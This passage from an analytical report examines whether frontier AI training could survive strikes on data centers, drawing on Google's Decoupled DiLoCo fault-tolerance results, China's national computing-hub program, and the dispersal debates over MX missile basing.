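4. The outer optimizer updates the shared fragment, and the syncer sends the result to every learner it can reach.
5. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives, about two steps after the exchange began.

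The learners keep training the whole time.

### How long the syncer waits

Google set the quorum to one learner, so in a run with eight learners, the syncer could still continue if seven dropped out. The drawback is that even when all eight are working, the syncer can proceed as soon as the fastest learner reports and leave out the rest.

The syncer therefore adds a short grace window, which uses time that would otherwise be idle. An exchange has two training steps in which to finish, so the spare time is

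slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

If a step takes 20 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 5 seconds, and synchronizing takes 15 seconds, the slack is 20 seconds. The syncer could wait almost that long for slower learners without making any learner pause.

Google tested the grace window with a small model on eight learners that used two generations of TPUs. The slowest learner was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of variation in speed.

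| Setting | Goodput | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The image score fell by nearly a third without the grace window. Adding the window cost the run no time and produced a model about as good as when the syncer waited for every update. The result also suggests that an operator could replace a lost site with older or slower chips, which would be easier to find than an exact match.

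### How much each learner counts

Learners that run at different speeds contribute different amounts of work, so the syncer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Both numbers are counted from the learner's last update. Suppose a healthy learner has taken 24 steps of one million tokens each. Counting tokens in millions, its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A learner running at half speed has taken 12 such steps, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. A learner that has lost half its chips may still take 24 steps, but with half a million tokens each, so it has processed 12 million tokens and its weight is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The formula gives more weight to the same number of tokens when they are processed in fewer, larger steps, which Google treats as higher-quality work.

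The number of learners also affects the size of the combined update. Google found that the learners' updates point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the plain average of M updates is only about 1/√M as long as a single update, or 35 percent for eight learners and 50 percent for four. For most of the model, Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update about the same size however many learners take part. After a strike, engineers might not have to retune the outer optimizer for the smaller number of learners.

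### Bringing a learner back

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly outdated parameters, and the next round of fragments brings it up to date. After a long one, it needs a fresh copy of the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy learner:

1. The returning learner connects to the syncer and waits for the next fragment, which carries a stamp recording the syncer's progress.
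2. It sends this stamp to a healthy learner and asks for a copy.
3. The healthy learner keeps training until it has seen the same stamp from the syncer, then sends its state in the background.
4. The returning learner stores any further updates from the syncer. Once the copy arrives, it applies them and starts training.

The stamp ensures that no update falls into a gap between the copy and the stored updates.

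Google allows 24 steps for the whole procedure. The other learners keep training during that time but have to wait if the copy takes longer. For a frontier model, this limit requires a fast connection. The parameters and optimizer state of a trillion-parameter model take up 12 terabytes, or 96,000 gigabits. To send them in 24 steps of 20 seconds, the connection has to carry

96,000 / 480 = 200 gigabits per second

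At 10 gigabits per second, the copy would take about 2.7 hours. Even if every other site paused for most of that time, the delay would be tiny compared with the weeks or months a destroyed site's chips would be missing.

A destroyed site will not return, but a replacement cluster can join in the same way. Google tested this by temporarily adding learners to a run that normally had four. Doubling the number to eight for part of the run cut training time by 25 percent. With data parallelism, the same extra chips increased training time by 2 percent, because copying the model to them and exchanging gradients with them took more time than they saved.

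### Saving a consistent checkpoint

In a synchronous run, all the chips are at the same step, so the software can save everything at step 10,000. Decoupled learners have no common step. Suppose the syncer saves its state at step 10,000, and a learner saves after receiving an update from the syncer's step 10,003. If the run restarted from these two files, the learner would contain an update that the syncer had not yet made. Engineers could search for older files that match, but if every machine saves on its own schedule, they might have to go back to the beginning of the run.

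Google solves this with a version of an algorithm that Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985:

1. At regular intervals, the syncer saves the shared parameters and the outer optimizer's state, then continues working.
2. Its next message to each learner includes its current step, which signals that a snapshot has begun. The learner then saves its own parameters and optimizer state.
3. The learner's next message to the syncer confirms the save.
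4. The syncer also saves any messages that were still on their way when it began the snapshot.
5. When every working learner has confirmed, the checkpoint is complete.

After a restart, the syncer handles the saved messages as if they had just arrived. If these messages weren't saved, the syncer and a learner could each be left waiting for a message that the other had already sent. Training continues during the snapshot. The syncer leaves any failed learner out of the snapshot, and after a restart that learner copies its state from another learner.

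Each machine writes its part of the checkpoint to its own directory. An operator worried about strikes would have to copy these directories off-site, starting with the syncer's. Any learner can get its state from another learner, but no learner holds the outer optimizer's state.

### Failures at 1.2 million simulated chips

The researchers had at most thousands of chips for their experiments, so they simulated the failures of a much larger cluster and applied them to real training runs.

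A simulator first wrote a schedule of failures. At one failure per chip per year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every

31.5 million seconds / 1.2 million ≈ 26 seconds

For each step, the simulator drew the number of failures from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a constant average rate. Each failure removed a whole slice of chips, which came back after a random delay. Regrouping the remaining chips took tens of seconds. In the real training run, learners then failed and recovered at the steps the simulator had listed, and batches shrank in proportion to the missing chips.

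| Arrangement of 1.2 million chips | Goodput | Time during which at least some chips were training |
|---|---|---|
| One synchronous group, no elasticity | 27% | 27% |
| One synchronous group with elasticity | 58% | 59% |
| 2 learners | 70% | 90% |
| 4 learners | 82% | 99% |
| 8 learners | 88% | 100% |
| 16 learners | 93% | 100% |

A run that would take 90 days without failures would take about 333 days at 27 percent goodput, 155 days at 58 percent and 102 days at 88 percent. Dividing the chips helps because each failure interrupts only one learner. A run split into eight learners of 150,000 chips has the same goodput as a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips.

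Google's announcement, by Douillard, compares 88 percent goodput with 27 percent. The fairer baseline is the 58 percent achieved with elasticity, since Gemini 2.5 already trained that way. The assumed failure rate, one every 26 seconds, is also high. Llama 3's record works out to one unexpected interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, and Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs works out to one per GPU every 3.4 years. At those rates, a cluster would need 4 to 7 million chips to have a failure every 26 seconds. In the simulation with 150,000 chips, which is closer to the size of today's largest runs, eight learners raised goodput from 88 to 98 percent.

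### Effects on the model

To check whether all these interruptions harm the model, Google trained versions of a model with 5 billion parameters on one trillion tokens:

| Training method | Simulated failures | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | None | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Data parallelism with elasticity | As in a cluster of 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | None | 69.8 | 58.8 |
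| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | As in a cluster of 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The average scores are nearly identical. Google got a similar result with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The researchers also trained three of the 5-billion-parameter models further, all in the same way, to answer questions and follow instructions. The results varied more. On a math test, the Decoupled DiLoCo model trained without failures scored 35.4 and the one trained with failures scored 28.7, compared with 23.8 for the data-parallel model. On a general knowledge test, they scored 18.6 and 18.3, compared with 21.4. Because the differences are large and favor different methods on different tests, these single scores are weak evidence for either method.

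Results were worse with 16 learners than with fewer. In tests of a 2-billion-parameter model without failures, the average image score was 33.6 with 16 learners and between 36.8 and 37.6 with two, four or eight. With simulated failures, 16 learners also had the lowest text and image scores. Google expects larger models and more training data to reduce the gap. Runs with eight learners provide some support for this. On text tests, the 2-billion-parameter model was 0.7 points behind data parallelism after 26 billion tokens but 0.4 points ahead after 1.3 trillion.

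An operator that split training among more learners at separate sites would lose a smaller share of its chips in a strike, but the model might be slightly worse.

### A real run over four American regions

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners across the United States. Three were in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says is achievable with existing internet links between data centers.

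Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data center. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower because it has to send the model's full gradient. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 192 gigabits and takes 38 to 96 seconds to send once. A typical fragment is about 8 gigabits and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, so the exchange could fit within a training step.

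Douillard announced that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The paper calls this a "somewhat contrived comparison," because anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. Microsoft, for example, has a dedicated network for its Fairwater sites. The test is good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo works over modest connections, but it does not show that data parallelism is impractical over long distances.

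Google's main bandwidth comparison is a simulation in which data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84. It assumes a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95 percent of the time. The 0.84 figure also depends on compressing the updates to 4 bits per number. Without compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, still 60 times less than data parallelism. In a separate test, 4-bit compression raised the model's loss by 0.09 percent, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32 percent.

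A frontier model would need more bandwidth. With one trillion parameters and 20-second steps, Google's schedule of one fragment per step would take about 33 gigabits per second, or about 8 with 4-bit compression.

### How a strike differs from the simulated failures

The simulated chip failures were independent and scattered across the cluster. With 1.2 million chips and 20-second steps, fewer than one chip failed per step on average. Destroying a site would make all 150,000 chips of one learner fail in the same step, which had practically no chance of happening in the simulation.

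Douillard reports a test closer to a strike, in which the system kept training after losing entire learners and took them back when they recovered. A strike would affect the surviving learners in much the same way, so they would probably continue without a pause. But a destroyed site would not come back as the learners in the test did. If one of eight equal learners is permanently lost, the run continues at 87.5 percent of its former speed until the operator finds other chips.

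Each learner reads from its own share of the training data, so after a permanent loss, engineers would also have to give the unread part of the lost learner's share to the others. They would have to extend the run too, because it ends after a set number of steps and each step would cover less text.

The syncer is a more serious weakness. Google's design assumes that a learner's shard of the syncer survives when the learner fails, and that the CPUs it runs on are highly stable. This is reasonable when accelerators break, but a strike could destroy a learner and its shard together if they were in the same building. The calculation that combines the updates would then be missing a shard, and the paper does not describe how the remaining shards would continue. If all the shards were at one site, a single strike could destroy the whole syncer.

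If the learners lost the syncer, they would keep training separately, since they never wait for it, and their models would drift apart until engineers started a new syncer from a checkpoint. If the checkpoint was lost too, engineers could try using one learner's parameters as the new shared model and starting the outer optimizer from zero. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the influence of earlier rounds falls by 90 percent within 22 rounds, or about three hours at 24 steps per round and 20 seconds per step. Losing the optimizer's history might therefore do little harm, but Google has not reported testing this.

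A standby syncer at another site would reduce the risk. Another option is to have no syncer and let learners exchange updates directly with a few others at a time, as *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes. If a learner fails, only the learners due to exchange updates with it are affected, provided the software can skip or reschedule the exchange.

The outcome is less clear when several learners fail at once. With a quorum of one, a single surviving learner could in principle continue the run, but Google keeps checkpoints as a fallback for extreme failures. Three of the eight learners in the multi-region run were in the West, so an attack that disabled that whole region would have removed 37.5 percent of the learners, compared with 12.5 percent for the loss of one.

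### Broken connections and outdated updates

A strike on a cable would leave a learner running but unable to reach the syncer. The syncer holds the shared model, so it would be clear which version to continue from, unlike in a two-site synchronous run. The isolated learner can keep training, but its work becomes less useful the longer it is cut off.

All asynchronous training has some version of this problem. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues explain that a machine may compute an update for one version of the model, which the software then applies to a newer version. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* limits how outdated a recovering learner can be, but *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) points out that no method in the DiLoCo family adjusts an update for its exact age.

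The weighting formula could even worsen the effects of a long separation. Suppose one of eight learners trains alone for 240 steps while the others receive updates every 24 steps. If the syncer accepted that learner's work on reconnection, it would give the learner 10 times the weight of any other, or 59 percent of the total, even though the learner had started from the oldest version of the model. Engineers could avoid this by making any learner that has been away too long discard its work and copy the model from a healthy learner.

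### A later test with three supercomputers

A test from October 2026 more closely resembled the permanent loss of a site. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run on three supercomputers: Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. Frontier and LUMI trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius continued the run alone. The researchers used an elastic form of DiLoCo rather than Google's system. They did not divide the training text among the sites in advance, because a slow site might never have finished its share.

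The run shows that training can continue after the sites where it began drop out. However, the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, even fewer than the models Google used. Distance also slowed training. A run on LUMI and Snellius processed 55,000 tokens per second, compared with 192,000 for centralized training. Each exchange between sites took 90 to 99 seconds regardless of how many training steps came between exchanges, so less frequent exchanges wasted less time. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, training took up 95 percent of each round.

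The size of a frontier model would also limit the number of learners, because each learner has to hold a complete copy of the model. If a copy needed 8,192 GPUs, as in Meta's test, 100,000 GPUs would make at most 12 learners, and a site with only 2,000 GPUs could not join unless the model were divided differently.

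## China's national computing network and East Data West Computing

Since February 2022, the Chinese government has been steering new data centers toward selected regions across the country and connecting them. The program is called East Data, West Computing because eastern cities produce most of the demand, while inland provinces have more land and renewable electricity. Whether spreading out data centers this way would protect a frontier training run from attack depends on how much computing each site holds and whether distant sites can train one model together.

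### Eight hubs and ten clusters

The government chose eight regions as national computing hubs in its 2021 *Implementation Plan for Computing Hubs*. Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, and Chengdu–Chongqing have many users. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have a suitable climate and plenty of renewable energy. Large data centers go into ten clusters within the hubs.

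Planners kept work that needs a quick response near its users and assigned background processing, offline analysis and backup storage to the inland hubs. In an interview republished as *Deepening the East Data, West Computing Project* (2024), the National Data Administration added AI model training to the work that could move west.

The program spreads data centers across the country but clusters them within each region. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports a target of placing more than 60 percent of new computing capacity in the hubs by the end of 2025. In 2024, the *Special Action Plan for the Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centers* directed builders of large data centers to prioritize the hub clusters.

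China measures its AI computing in petaflops. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. In August 2025, the hubs had 620,000 of the country's 780,000 petaflops, or 79 percent, according to Xinhua (2025). By the end of July 2026, the national total had reached 2.45 million petaflops. The hubs, together with three newer areas where the government plans computing and electricity jointly, held more than 85 percent of it, according to DoNews' summary of official figures (2026).

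### What the government wants from the program

The published aims are economic and environmental. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) lists more computing power, better use of resources, and support for less developed regions with renewable energy. The 2021 plan also covers land, water and the efficient use of electricity, and warns against a rush of unneeded construction.

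"Security" in these documents mostly means protecting networks, cloud platforms and data. The National Data Administration's examples include ranges for practicing cyberattack and defense. In 2026 Zhong Zhihong, chief engineer of the industry ministry, called for fast and resilient transmission channels (Shao, 2026, *New Steps in Coordinating Computing Nationwide*). Zhong was referring to network links, not to data centers surviving an attack. Military planners may well value the dispersal, but the program's stated aims explain the choice of regions without a military motive.

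### A national network with many owners

The next stage is a national integrated computing network, which the government included in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Gao Wen, director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said computing should become as convenient to use as electricity, according to Xinhua's *Building the Computing Network* (2026).

The comparison to a power grid works better for small jobs than for frontier training. A kilowatt-hour from one power plant can replace a kilowatt-hour from another, but a training run needs thousands of compatible chips with a fast network between them. A scheduler can send a whole job to any site with enough free capacity, but splitting one job across several sites is much harder.

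The government's plans mainly describe sending whole jobs to data centers. Under the *Construction Plan for National Computing Interconnection Nodes*, regional and industry centers will register computing resources, trade them and assign tasks. The *Action Plan for Interconnecting Computing Resources* calls for common standards by 2026 and standardized connections among all publicly available computing by 2028.

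By late August 2026, a national test platform was monitoring 1.45 million petaflops, and more than 20 scheduling operators had joined it, according to Yicai (2026). The monitored capacity is about 59 percent of the July total. Monitoring a cluster's capacity doesn't give the government control over it, though. Shao lists scattered facilities, incomplete inventories, slow monitoring and weak coordination between regions among the remaining problems. *Construction of the National Computing Network Accelerates* (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026) reports that in June a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, said scheduling technology still needed a breakthrough.

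After a strike, an operator looking for replacement chips could use even an incomplete register to see which clusters are large enough and whom to ask.

Differences between chips would limit where a training run could move. Chinese data centers use several domestic brands as well as Nvidia GPUs, and each domestic brand has its own software. Epoch AI describes this software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Moving a run from one Huawei Ascend cluster to another would be much easier than moving it to a different brand, and combining brands in one run would be harder still. Google mixed chips of different speeds in a test of Decoupled DiLoCo, but all of them were its own TPUs.

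### Delay and bandwidth between hubs

The hubs have met their main delay target. The 2021 plan called for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds each way between a cluster and its users. By the end of 2025, China had built 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and the delay from every province to the hubs was below 20 milliseconds, according to Liu Yuanyuan. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set tighter targets of 5 milliseconds within a hub and 1 millisecond within a city.

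These delays are short enough for sites to exchange gradients. Bandwidth is more uncertain, because the number of cables does not show how many fibers they contain or what share of them a training run could reserve. Epoch AI's 23-site design assumes about 50 terabits per second for each pair of fibers. At that rate, eight dedicated pairs would match Microsoft's stated maximum of 400 terabits per second for the network connecting its Fairwater sites. China's state-owned telecom companies could probably provide this capacity between two hubs if the government made it a priority.

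A public demonstration used much less. The Future Network Test Facility, a national research network also known as CENI, sent 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The distance was about 1,000 kilometers. The average speed was

72 × 8 / (1.6 × 3,600) = 0.1 terabits per second

or 100 gigabits per second. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese outlets compared this with nearly two years over the public internet. That comparison assumes a connection of only about 9 megabits per second, slower than many home lines.

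A connection of 100 gigabits per second is enough to copy the checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model or to train one with DiLoCo. But an ordinary gradient exchange would take 160 seconds after every 20-second step, so synchronous training would need a much faster connection.

### Chinese tests of long-distance training

China Telecom has tested synchronous training over 120 kilometers of installed fiber. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports that the company used 1,024 GPUs to train a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. Each wavelength of light in the fiber carried 800 gigabits per second. China Telecom used data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. If the pipeline ran between sites, losing one site would have left the other with only part of the model.

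The Future Network Test Facility covers much longer distances. Aliyeva (2025), in *China unveils largest AI supercomputer*, gives the span as more than 2,000 kilometers and mentions models with hundreds of billions of parameters. According to Gizmodo, the facility's director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that the linked computing centers are 98 percent as efficient as a single center.

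| Test | Distance | Chips and model | Efficiency compared with one site | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 120 km | 1,024 GPUs; 175 billion parameters | More than 95% | China Telecom |
| Future Network Test Facility | More than 2,000 km | Chips not given; "hundreds of billions" of parameters | 98% | Liu Yunjie, project director |
| Nvidia, for comparison | About 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs; 340 billion parameters | More than 96% | Nvidia |

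China Telecom's result is plausible because Nvidia achieved about the same efficiency over a much longer distance. Liu's 98 percent figure is harder to assess because it describes the linked system as a whole rather than a specified training run. The facility is mainly a network on which researchers can run thousands of separate experiments, with 55,000 kilometers of fiber across 40 cities, so headlines calling it a supercomputer are misleading.

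Chinese engineers, like American companies, justify this work by saying that single sites do not have enough capacity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend large-scale cooperation between computing centers for this reason in *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network*, and researchers at China Telecom and Huawei make a similar argument in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. The two Chinese figures, like Nvidia's, apply only while every site is working.

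### Empty racks and a shortage of AI computing

Reports of idle Chinese data centers suggest that an operator could easily find spare capacity after a strike. The government has treated low use as a serious problem. In 2024 it set a target of filling at least 60 percent of racks nationwide by the end of 2025. It also told cities not to plan new clusters or large data centers if existing ones had been open for more than a year and were less than half full.

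Chinese officials and companies often blame poor coordination. Local governments and companies built facilities separately and to different standards, creating what Xinhua calls "computing islands." Cao Zhiguang, an executive at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that scheduling jobs across centers had raised use of the network's resources from below 50 percent to full capacity.

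*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts more weight on the kind of data centers China built. It counts more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Many date from a time when operators rented small amounts of space to many customers, so China has both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity. The paper also warns that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

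These explanations are compatible, but the second matters more for a frontier run, because a scheduler can assign work to idle accelerators but not to empty racks. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, write that modern AI servers tend to need more than 10 times as much power in the same space as the industry average. An old building may not have enough electricity or cooling for them.

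Better scheduling could make recovery harder by leaving less spare capacity. If every AI cluster is full, the operator of a destroyed site has to interrupt someone else's work to continue its own. The government could order the interruption, but the chips would still be spread over many buildings. If all 2.45 million petaflops were divided equally among 1,000 facilities, each would have the equivalent of about 2,500 H100s, while one copy of the model in Meta's test used 8,192 GPUs.

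### How much one run could use

The national total is therefore a poor measure of the computing available for one frontier run. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, estimated its power capacity from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

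That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If chips achieve 30 percent of their peak speed, a run of the same size at Horinger would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 21 million seconds

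or about 240 days. The other rows use the same calculation:

| Computing used | H100-equivalents | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 240 days |
| Three sites of Horinger's size | 243,000 | 80 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 17 days |
| All the AI computing China reported for July 2026 | About 2.5 million | 8 days |

The last row is unrealistic because it would require every owner to give up its chips and every type of chip to work together without loss. Even then, China's entire reported capacity would be only about twice that of the largest American site.

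A Chinese company that wanted to finish such a run within three months would need about three of the country's largest sites, unless it could use computing abroad. It would therefore have a reason to develop multi-site training even if nobody threatened its data centers. For now, the operators appear to be planning for concentrated training. According to Shao, China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, described several centers with 10,000 accelerators each, alongside a distributed network for inference (running finished models).

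Domestic chips also make the inland hubs' electricity more valuable, because they use more power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figure for Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta is about 0.8 kilowatts. The same page projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be a small fraction of Colossus 2's present capacity.

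### How much protection the program offers

The program would protect saved models well. Hubs in different parts of the country are much farther apart than the Amazon zones that Iran damaged, and storing backups is already one of the inland hubs' official tasks. A developer training in the east could keep every checkpoint in Guizhou or Gansu at little extra cost.

Spreading data centers across many sites would also protect China's computing as a whole. A site of Horinger's size holds about 3 percent of the reported total, so an attacker would have to destroy many sites to disable most of it. But a training run that used only one such site would lose all its chips if that site were destroyed. A cluster can contain many separate data centers, so a single strike would not destroy all of it, but a regional blackout or a series of attacks could disable a lot of its capacity. In the Horinger area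 alone, 26 computing centers are under construction, according to CCTV's *The Computing Network Speeds Up* (2026).

China might rebuild the structure of a lost site faster than the United States could. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely complete 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months, with few of the power and labor shortages that delay American projects. The national grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030. Obtaining large transformers, which would probably delay rebuilding in the United States, may therefore be less of an obstacle in China.

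Replacing chips lost in a strike would be a larger problem. Horinger had used about 11 percent of all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. In the United States, the racks for a gigawatt site cost about as much as Nvidia sells in two weeks. Export controls limit both the chips China can buy and those Huawei can make, so dispersing the existing chips would not make lost ones easier to replace.

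The largest Chinese companies have some protection outside the government's program. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it, so it may be able to move a training run between its own clusters. Chinese companies also lease data centers abroad and rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers. A strike inside China would leave those chips intact, but a foreign government could cut off access to them during the same crisis.

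## The MX missile: an earlier attempt to survive attack by dispersal

China spread out its data centers mainly for land, electricity and regional development. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to disperse a new nuclear missile, the MX, solely so that it could survive an attack. Analysts worked out how many targets the plan would need and what they would cost, and we can check whether much of their reasoning applies to data centers.

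### Why silos stopped being safe

The United States kept 1,054 long-range missiles in underground silos at known locations. The silos had protected them for almost two decades because Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to hit a silo squarely. But *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979) projected that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles with about 2,000 of its 6,000 or more warheads. Stronger concrete would no longer help much.

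The MX made the problem worse in one respect, because it would carry ten warheads. One or two Soviet warheads that hit its silo would destroy all ten.

Some critics thought the danger was mostly theoretical. Medalia (1981) summarizes their case in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ever flown ICBMs over the North Pole, the first explosions might disable warheads arriving soon after, and an attack with thousands of warheads would have to work nearly perfectly the first time. The usual reply was that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could do.

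A basing mode was planners' term for a way of keeping the missiles, including where to put them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, found five that seemed feasible, but each had serious risks, high costs or other major drawbacks. None was likely to protect the MX until close to 1990.

### 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

In September 1979, President Carter chose a plan to hide each of 200 missiles in its own cluster of 23 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Crews would occasionally move the missile from one shelter to another. The shelters would be about 6,000 feet (1.8 kilometers) apart, according to Time, so that one warhead could not destroy two. To be sure of destroying one missile, the Soviet Union would have to attack all 23 shelters.

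Air Force planners expected to face about 2,700 accurate Soviet warheads, assuming that an arms control treaty, SALT II, limited their number. If each had an 85 percent chance of destroying its shelter, the number of surviving missiles would be

200 × (1 − 0.85 × 2,700 / 4,600) ≈ 100

A smaller system would have cost 70 percent as much as the full one but provided only about 2 percent of the protection. The Reagan administration considered putting 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, which would have cost $28.7 billion instead of $40.7 billion. An attacker with 2,700 warheads could attack every shelter twice. If each shelter had a 15 percent chance of surviving one warhead, only 0.15², or about 2 percent, would survive both, and with them about two missiles. Soule and Davison called such a system indivisible, because it protects very little until the shelters outnumber the warheads.

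The plan also depended on hiding which shelters were occupied. A missile gives off heat, sound and chemical traces, and it distorts the magnetic field around it. Every empty shelter would therefore contain a 250-ton arch of steel and concrete that imitated a missile and its launcher. Whenever the transporter visited one shelter, it would stop at all 23 and either exchange something or pretend to. If the Soviet Union learned to detect any one difference between occupied and empty shelters, it would need to attack only 200 instead of 4,600. Medalia reports that the Office of Technology Assessment compared hiding the missiles to inventing a new technology.

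### The cost-exchange ratio

If the Soviet Union built more warheads, the United States would have to build more shelters. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of adding a target divided by the attacker's cost of hitting it, shows which side could better afford this race. When the ratio is below 1, adding a target costs the defender less than hitting it costs the attacker.

Soule and Davison based their estimates on a somewhat larger system, with 310 missiles in 5,500 shelters. If the Soviet Union had 4,500 more warheads than expected, the United States could offset them with another 5,500 shelters for up to $14 billion, or about $2.5 million each. It would need more shelters than there were extra warheads because about a third of all the shelters had to survive. For each additional Soviet warhead, the United States would therefore pay

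$14 billion / 4,500 ≈ $3.1 million

American prices give a rough idea of what the Soviet Union would have paid. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), known as the Scowcroft Commission, put the cost of installing 100 MX missiles in existing silos at $14.6 billion over five years, or about $15 million per warhead. If new Soviet missiles cost as much, the ratio would be 3.1 / 15, or about 0.2, giving the shelters a large cost advantage.

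But the Soviet Union could also have divided the payloads of its existing missiles into more and smaller warheads. Soule and Davison calculated that 820 missiles could carry 15,000 smaller warheads instead of 5,928 larger ones. The United States would have had to spend $13 billion more in response, or about $1.5 million per added Soviet warhead. If dividing the payloads cost the Soviet Union only $1 million per added warhead, the ratio of American to Soviet spending would be 1.5, which favors the attacker.

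SALT II would have restricted this, but the United States never ratified it, and it was due to expire in 1985, about five years before workers finished the shelters. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated how far the system might have to grow without a treaty. Medalia gives its figures, which appear below with the original plan:

| Soviet warheads aimed at the shelters | Missiles needed | Shelters needed | Missiles surviving |
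|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 (original plan) | 200 | 4,600 | About 100 |
| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 360 | 8,250 | About 100 |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 550 | 12,500 | About 100 |

The United States would also have had to choose the number of shelters years in advance, without knowing how many warheads they would face.

### Opposition in Nevada and Utah

The Air Force said it would close only 33 square miles to the public, but the shelters and their roads would have spread over a much larger area. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980) records hearings that Senators Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah had requested. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70 percent of Utahns belonged, asked the government to find an alternative. It worried about scarce water, the fragile desert and the arrival of tens of thousands of temporary workers and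 their families. It also warned that the shelters would draw an attack that could destroy most of what its members had built. Ranchers, Native Americans and environmentalists had similar objections.

Ronald Reagan had criticized the plan during the 1980 campaign and abandoned it as president in October 1981. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces later judged that the shelters would have protected the missiles reasonably well. It decided against them because of local opposition and the risk that the United States would have to keep adding shelters as the Soviets added warheads.

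### Dense Pack, mobile launchers and a return to silos

In November 1982, Reagan proposed nearly the opposite of dispersal, a plan called Dense Pack that would put 100 missiles in 100 new silos very close together. Blast and debris from the first attacking warheads to explode would destroy or deflect those behind them, an effect called fratricide. The plan needed much less land than dispersal, and a compact group of silos would be easier to defend with antimissile weapons.

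However, Dense Pack required silos so strong that one warhead could not destroy two, and no one had yet shown that such silos could be built. Scientists also did not fully understand fratricide. The plan would have cost $22.9 billion from 1984 to 1988. Congress refused to fund production of the missile under this plan, and in January 1983 Reagan asked the Scowcroft Commission to find another way to base it.

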